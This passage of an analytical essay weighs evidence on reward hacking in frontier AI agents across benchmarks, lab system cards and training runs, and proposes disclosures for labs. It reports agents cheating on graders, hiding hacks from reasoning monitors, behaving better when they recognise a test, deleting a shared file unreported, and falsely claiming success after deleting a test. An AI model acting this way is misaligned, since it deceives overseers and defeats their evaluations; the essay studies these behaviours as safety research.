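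Supporters of the structural account can reply that every model in these tests still cheated some of the time. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. AISI notes that people had reported this kind of behaviour in frontier models more than a year earlier, and infers that it may not be easy to train away robustly.

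SpecBench also gives this side an argument about longer tasks. The gap it measures widens by an average of 28 points for each tenfold increase in code size. If that rate applied equally to every model, a stronger model's 10-point improvement would disappear once developers gave it tasks with about 2.3 times as much code. However, code size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

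The part of the benchmark closest to a test of the growth claim tracks agents as they revise their code against the same visible tests. More revision did not remove the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, the gap started small and clearly widened after later steps. The agents optimized against an unchanged grader, but they did so only by searching for better code while their weights stayed the same, so the result doesn't show what longer RL would do.

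Both accounts are consistent with all these figures because neither yields a firm prediction about released models. Some supporters of the structural account expect repairs to work well in the short term, so a low rate of reward hacking today doesn't refute it. A rate above zero would refute the fixable account only if it exceeded a threshold that its supporters had agreed to in advance.

METR's result also undermines attempts to plot hacking against capability, because such a plot needs a measure of capability that does not depend on hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon could be 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats hacking.

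### Different tests count different things

The reported frequency of cheating depends heavily on the measure used. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary prompt, models passed in 41.5% of attempts but passed without cheating in only 26.1%. The hack rate was therefore 15.4% of attempts with that prompt, and the hack share was 37.1% of passes. Earlier audits of similar tasks had reported cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts.

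| Test | What counts as cheating | Reported as |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Tricking the scoring system, meeting a goal by means that defeat its purpose, or overstepping a limit | Share of runs |
| AISI | Any action outside the task's scope or rules, whether or not it works | Share of attempts |
| METR | Exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies | Effect on the time horizon |
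| SpecBench | Passing visible tests but failing hidden ones, which includes honest bugs | Difference between two scores |
| Kouremetis | Getting the answer illegitimately, for example from a published solution | Share of passes |

In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent has to free up space in a shared file store. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. SpecBench has no way to count this clearly bad behaviour. However, it would count an honest attempt at a program whose features fail to work together, which is not cheating under Gray Swan's definition.

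*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies Roth and colleagues' method of planting exploits to command-line tasks. Its hacking rates cover only the planted exploits.

These differences make it risky to combine results into a trend. GPT-5.6 Sol had METR's highest detected cheating rate in June, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1% on Gray Swan's tracker in November. OpenAI may have reduced cheating between the two models, but differences between the tests could explain part of the contrast. A long series of results on one fixed test would be better evidence. As recently as May 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) noted a lack of public, systematic evaluations of how often models game their tasks.

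Instructions can change the rate of cheating as much as a new model does. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. This 3.9-fold drop is slightly larger than the difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on the tracker. The graders and the models' training were the same under every prompt. However, cheating rose in four models under the stronger prompts, and some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test infrastructure.

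A measured hack rate can depend on one ambiguous phrase in the prompt. In a small chess experiment described in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told an Astra model from OpenAI that the task would evaluate its own ability at chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. After Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it used the engine in none of five games. An evaluator who used only the first prompt could have reported a 100% hack rate for this model, even though a closely related model scored 0.8% on the tracker. Whether those 20 games count as hacking depends on whether a reasonable reader would have thought the engine was allowed.

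Rates of reward hacking can also change when models work in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. Of the agents that saw a cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When these agents moved to a new problem with no record of earlier submissions, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheating. A low rate of cheating by an agent working alone is therefore weak evidence about teams of agents.

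### What changes between one model and the next

Even a perfect series of measurements on one test would not reveal why the rate changed. Between two releases, a developer can change at least five things that affect it:

- **RL compute:** the new model may have had more training overall but less on the tasks where hacking pays.
- **Graders:** repairs may have stopped known exploits from earning reward.
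- **Data:** the training tasks may have become easier to solve honestly, or the examples used before RL may have contained fewer hacks.
- **Safety training:** the developer may have taught the model not to cheat after an RL stage that rewarded cheating as much as before.
- **Monitoring:** penalties for flagged attempts may have removed hacks, or only the hacks that the monitor recognizes.

A decline in hacking caused by better graders and cleaner data would support the fixable account if they were affordable. A decline caused by safety training is harder to interpret, because the training might make a released model safe to use while the underlying RL produces more hacking each time. The growth claim would then be true even though the tracker showed a decline.

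An outsider who sees only the decline from 14.1% to 4.1% cannot tell whether hardening can keep up with compute. In the earlier formula, the hack rate is proportional to C^b · E^(−c), where C is compute and E is hardening effort. Suppose that the decline reflects the hack rate in training, that only these two factors changed, and that compute rose fourfold. If b is 0.3 and c is 0.6, Anthropic would have needed about 16 times as much hardening effort. If b is 0.6 and c is 0.3, it would have needed about 980 times as much. In the first case, the effort needed to hold the hack rate steady grows more slowly than compute, as the fixable account requires. In the second, it grows faster than compute and soon becomes impractical.

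Developers also choose which checkpoint to release, and they are unlikely to pick one that cheats constantly. Hacking took over in six of Wong and colleagues' ten runs on easier problems. A developer who trained ten such models and released one of the other four would have a product that seldom hacks, even though the training process usually leads to hacking.

The chosen model may then behave differently because it recognizes a test. METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of test runs and never cheats in those, but cheats in 8% of the rest. Its measured rate would be 0.8%, a tenth of its rate when it thinks the work is real. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. This helps against memorization, but a model can still notice that a situation looks artificial.

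Records of real use avoid much of this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, Transluce, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained severe cases of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained severe cases of an agent evading a monitor. One agent deleted a test it could not convert, then said it had converted the set. These rates are a useful check on laboratory tests, but nobody controlled the tasks or the models' training.

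### A misleading fall in a Google training run

A training run at Google shows how a measure of hacking can fall while hacking increases. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small existing run, separate from any production model, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

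During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent. Anyone who monitored the run by searching for those terms would have seen a large improvement. But features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the change looks like this for every 100 hacks at the start:

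| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Silent hacks became about four times as common, and openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. The drop in terminology therefore made even the decline in open hacking look larger than it was.

Google could attribute the drop in mentions of hacking to the pressure on the reasoning because it had a comparable run without that pressure. In that run, the training process could no longer see the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The public figures lack this kind of matched comparison. However, Google's comparison tests the effect of pressure on the reasoning, not the effect of a sounder grader. The 26% rise is also only slight evidence for the growth claim, because it is a rise in the hack rate, not the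 hack share.

The case doesn't show that other developers' low rates are misleading in the same way. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the written reasoning, which reduces the pressure to conceal cheating. But even without a known penalty, the reasoning may not reveal it. In AISI's tests, models often cheated without reasoning about it beforehand. When asked afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. A monitor that relies on either the reasoning or the later answers could miss much of the behaviour.

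METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could detect such problems. If later models showed much less of it, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to evade detection. METR says that telling real improvement from evasion requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

### What the labs have published about training

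Developers acknowledge reward hacking in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 as showing that both models reward hack. According to the trade publication R&D World, the GPT-5.6 card mentions "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". These admissions confirm that the problem persists in released models. For them to help show whether reward hacking is structural or fixable, developers would also need to report how often the model reward hacks, how much RL it was trained with, and the state of the graders at the time.

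Some disclosures cover training itself. Anthropic monitored for grader awareness, and Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking rose across o3 checkpoints. Both concern what the model represents or responds to, and neither compares sound graders with faulty ones.

Labs can measure reward hacking during training. *CoT Monitoring* describes how OpenAI researchers used an older model, GPT-4o, to watch for it during a frontier training run in 2025. A monitor that could read the written reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. The Google run shows the limits of such a monitor once training puts pressure on the reasoning, but a lab that avoids this pressure could measure the hack rate of every checkpoint at modest cost.

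### Disclosures that would help

Four disclosures would make the labs' data far more informative:

1. **RL compute at each checkpoint.** Outsiders could then plot hacking against training instead of against release dates.
2. **A log of grader changes.** Each entry would give the date, the type of fault, how many tasks it affected, and the hours or money spent on the repair. General Reasoning's account of the repairs during Avalon-M1's training is a partial precedent, but it leaves out the hours and the money.
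3. **Hack rates under a frozen grader.** The lab would store one version of the grader and score attempts from every checkpoint with it, using a separate reference grader to find the false positives. It should report the hack share too, and do this before safety training as well as after.
4. **One run with the old graders.** The lab would train its new starting model for a while against the graders from the previous generation, with the tasks, compute and other settings unchanged.

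Labs can publish the first two as ratios. In the formula, b and c depend only on the factors by which compute and hardening effort rose between checkpoints, so a lab could report that compute increased fourfold and hardening effort sixteenfold without giving either amount.

The fourth disclosure is the most expensive, but the others cannot replace it if a lab always increases hardening in step with compute. Suppose hardening effort quadruples every time compute doubles. The hack rate then falls by 19% per doubling of compute both when b = 0.1 and c = 0.2 and when b = 0.9 and c = 0.6. The ratio b/c is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so the two cases support opposite accounts, but no number of checkpoints from such a process would distinguish them. Against the old, unrepaired graders, the hack rate would rise by 7% per doubling in the first case and by 87% in the second.

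The run with old graders would also separate the effect of the repairs from the effect of changes in the model. If hacking returned to its former level or higher, the repairs probably caused much of the decline. If it stayed low, the new starting model or its data would be a better explanation, and the decline would be little evidence of how well hardening works. Instead of repeating a full production run, the lab could train a branch just long enough for the previous generation's exploits to become dominant.

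The clearest reason for secrecy in METR's report is intellectual property. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and says it changed no conclusions as a result. It thinks developers can reasonably protect technical details they share with evaluators. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

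Labs may have other reasons not to run these experiments or publish the results. A run with old graders uses compute to produce a model that nobody intends to release, and a lab that was the only one to publish its hack rates would look worse than its competitors. A detailed log of exploits could also end up in the training data of later models and teach them what to try. Gray Swan withholds its test items for a similar reason. Labs could reduce this risk by publishing only the categories of faults and giving the full log to an outside evaluator.
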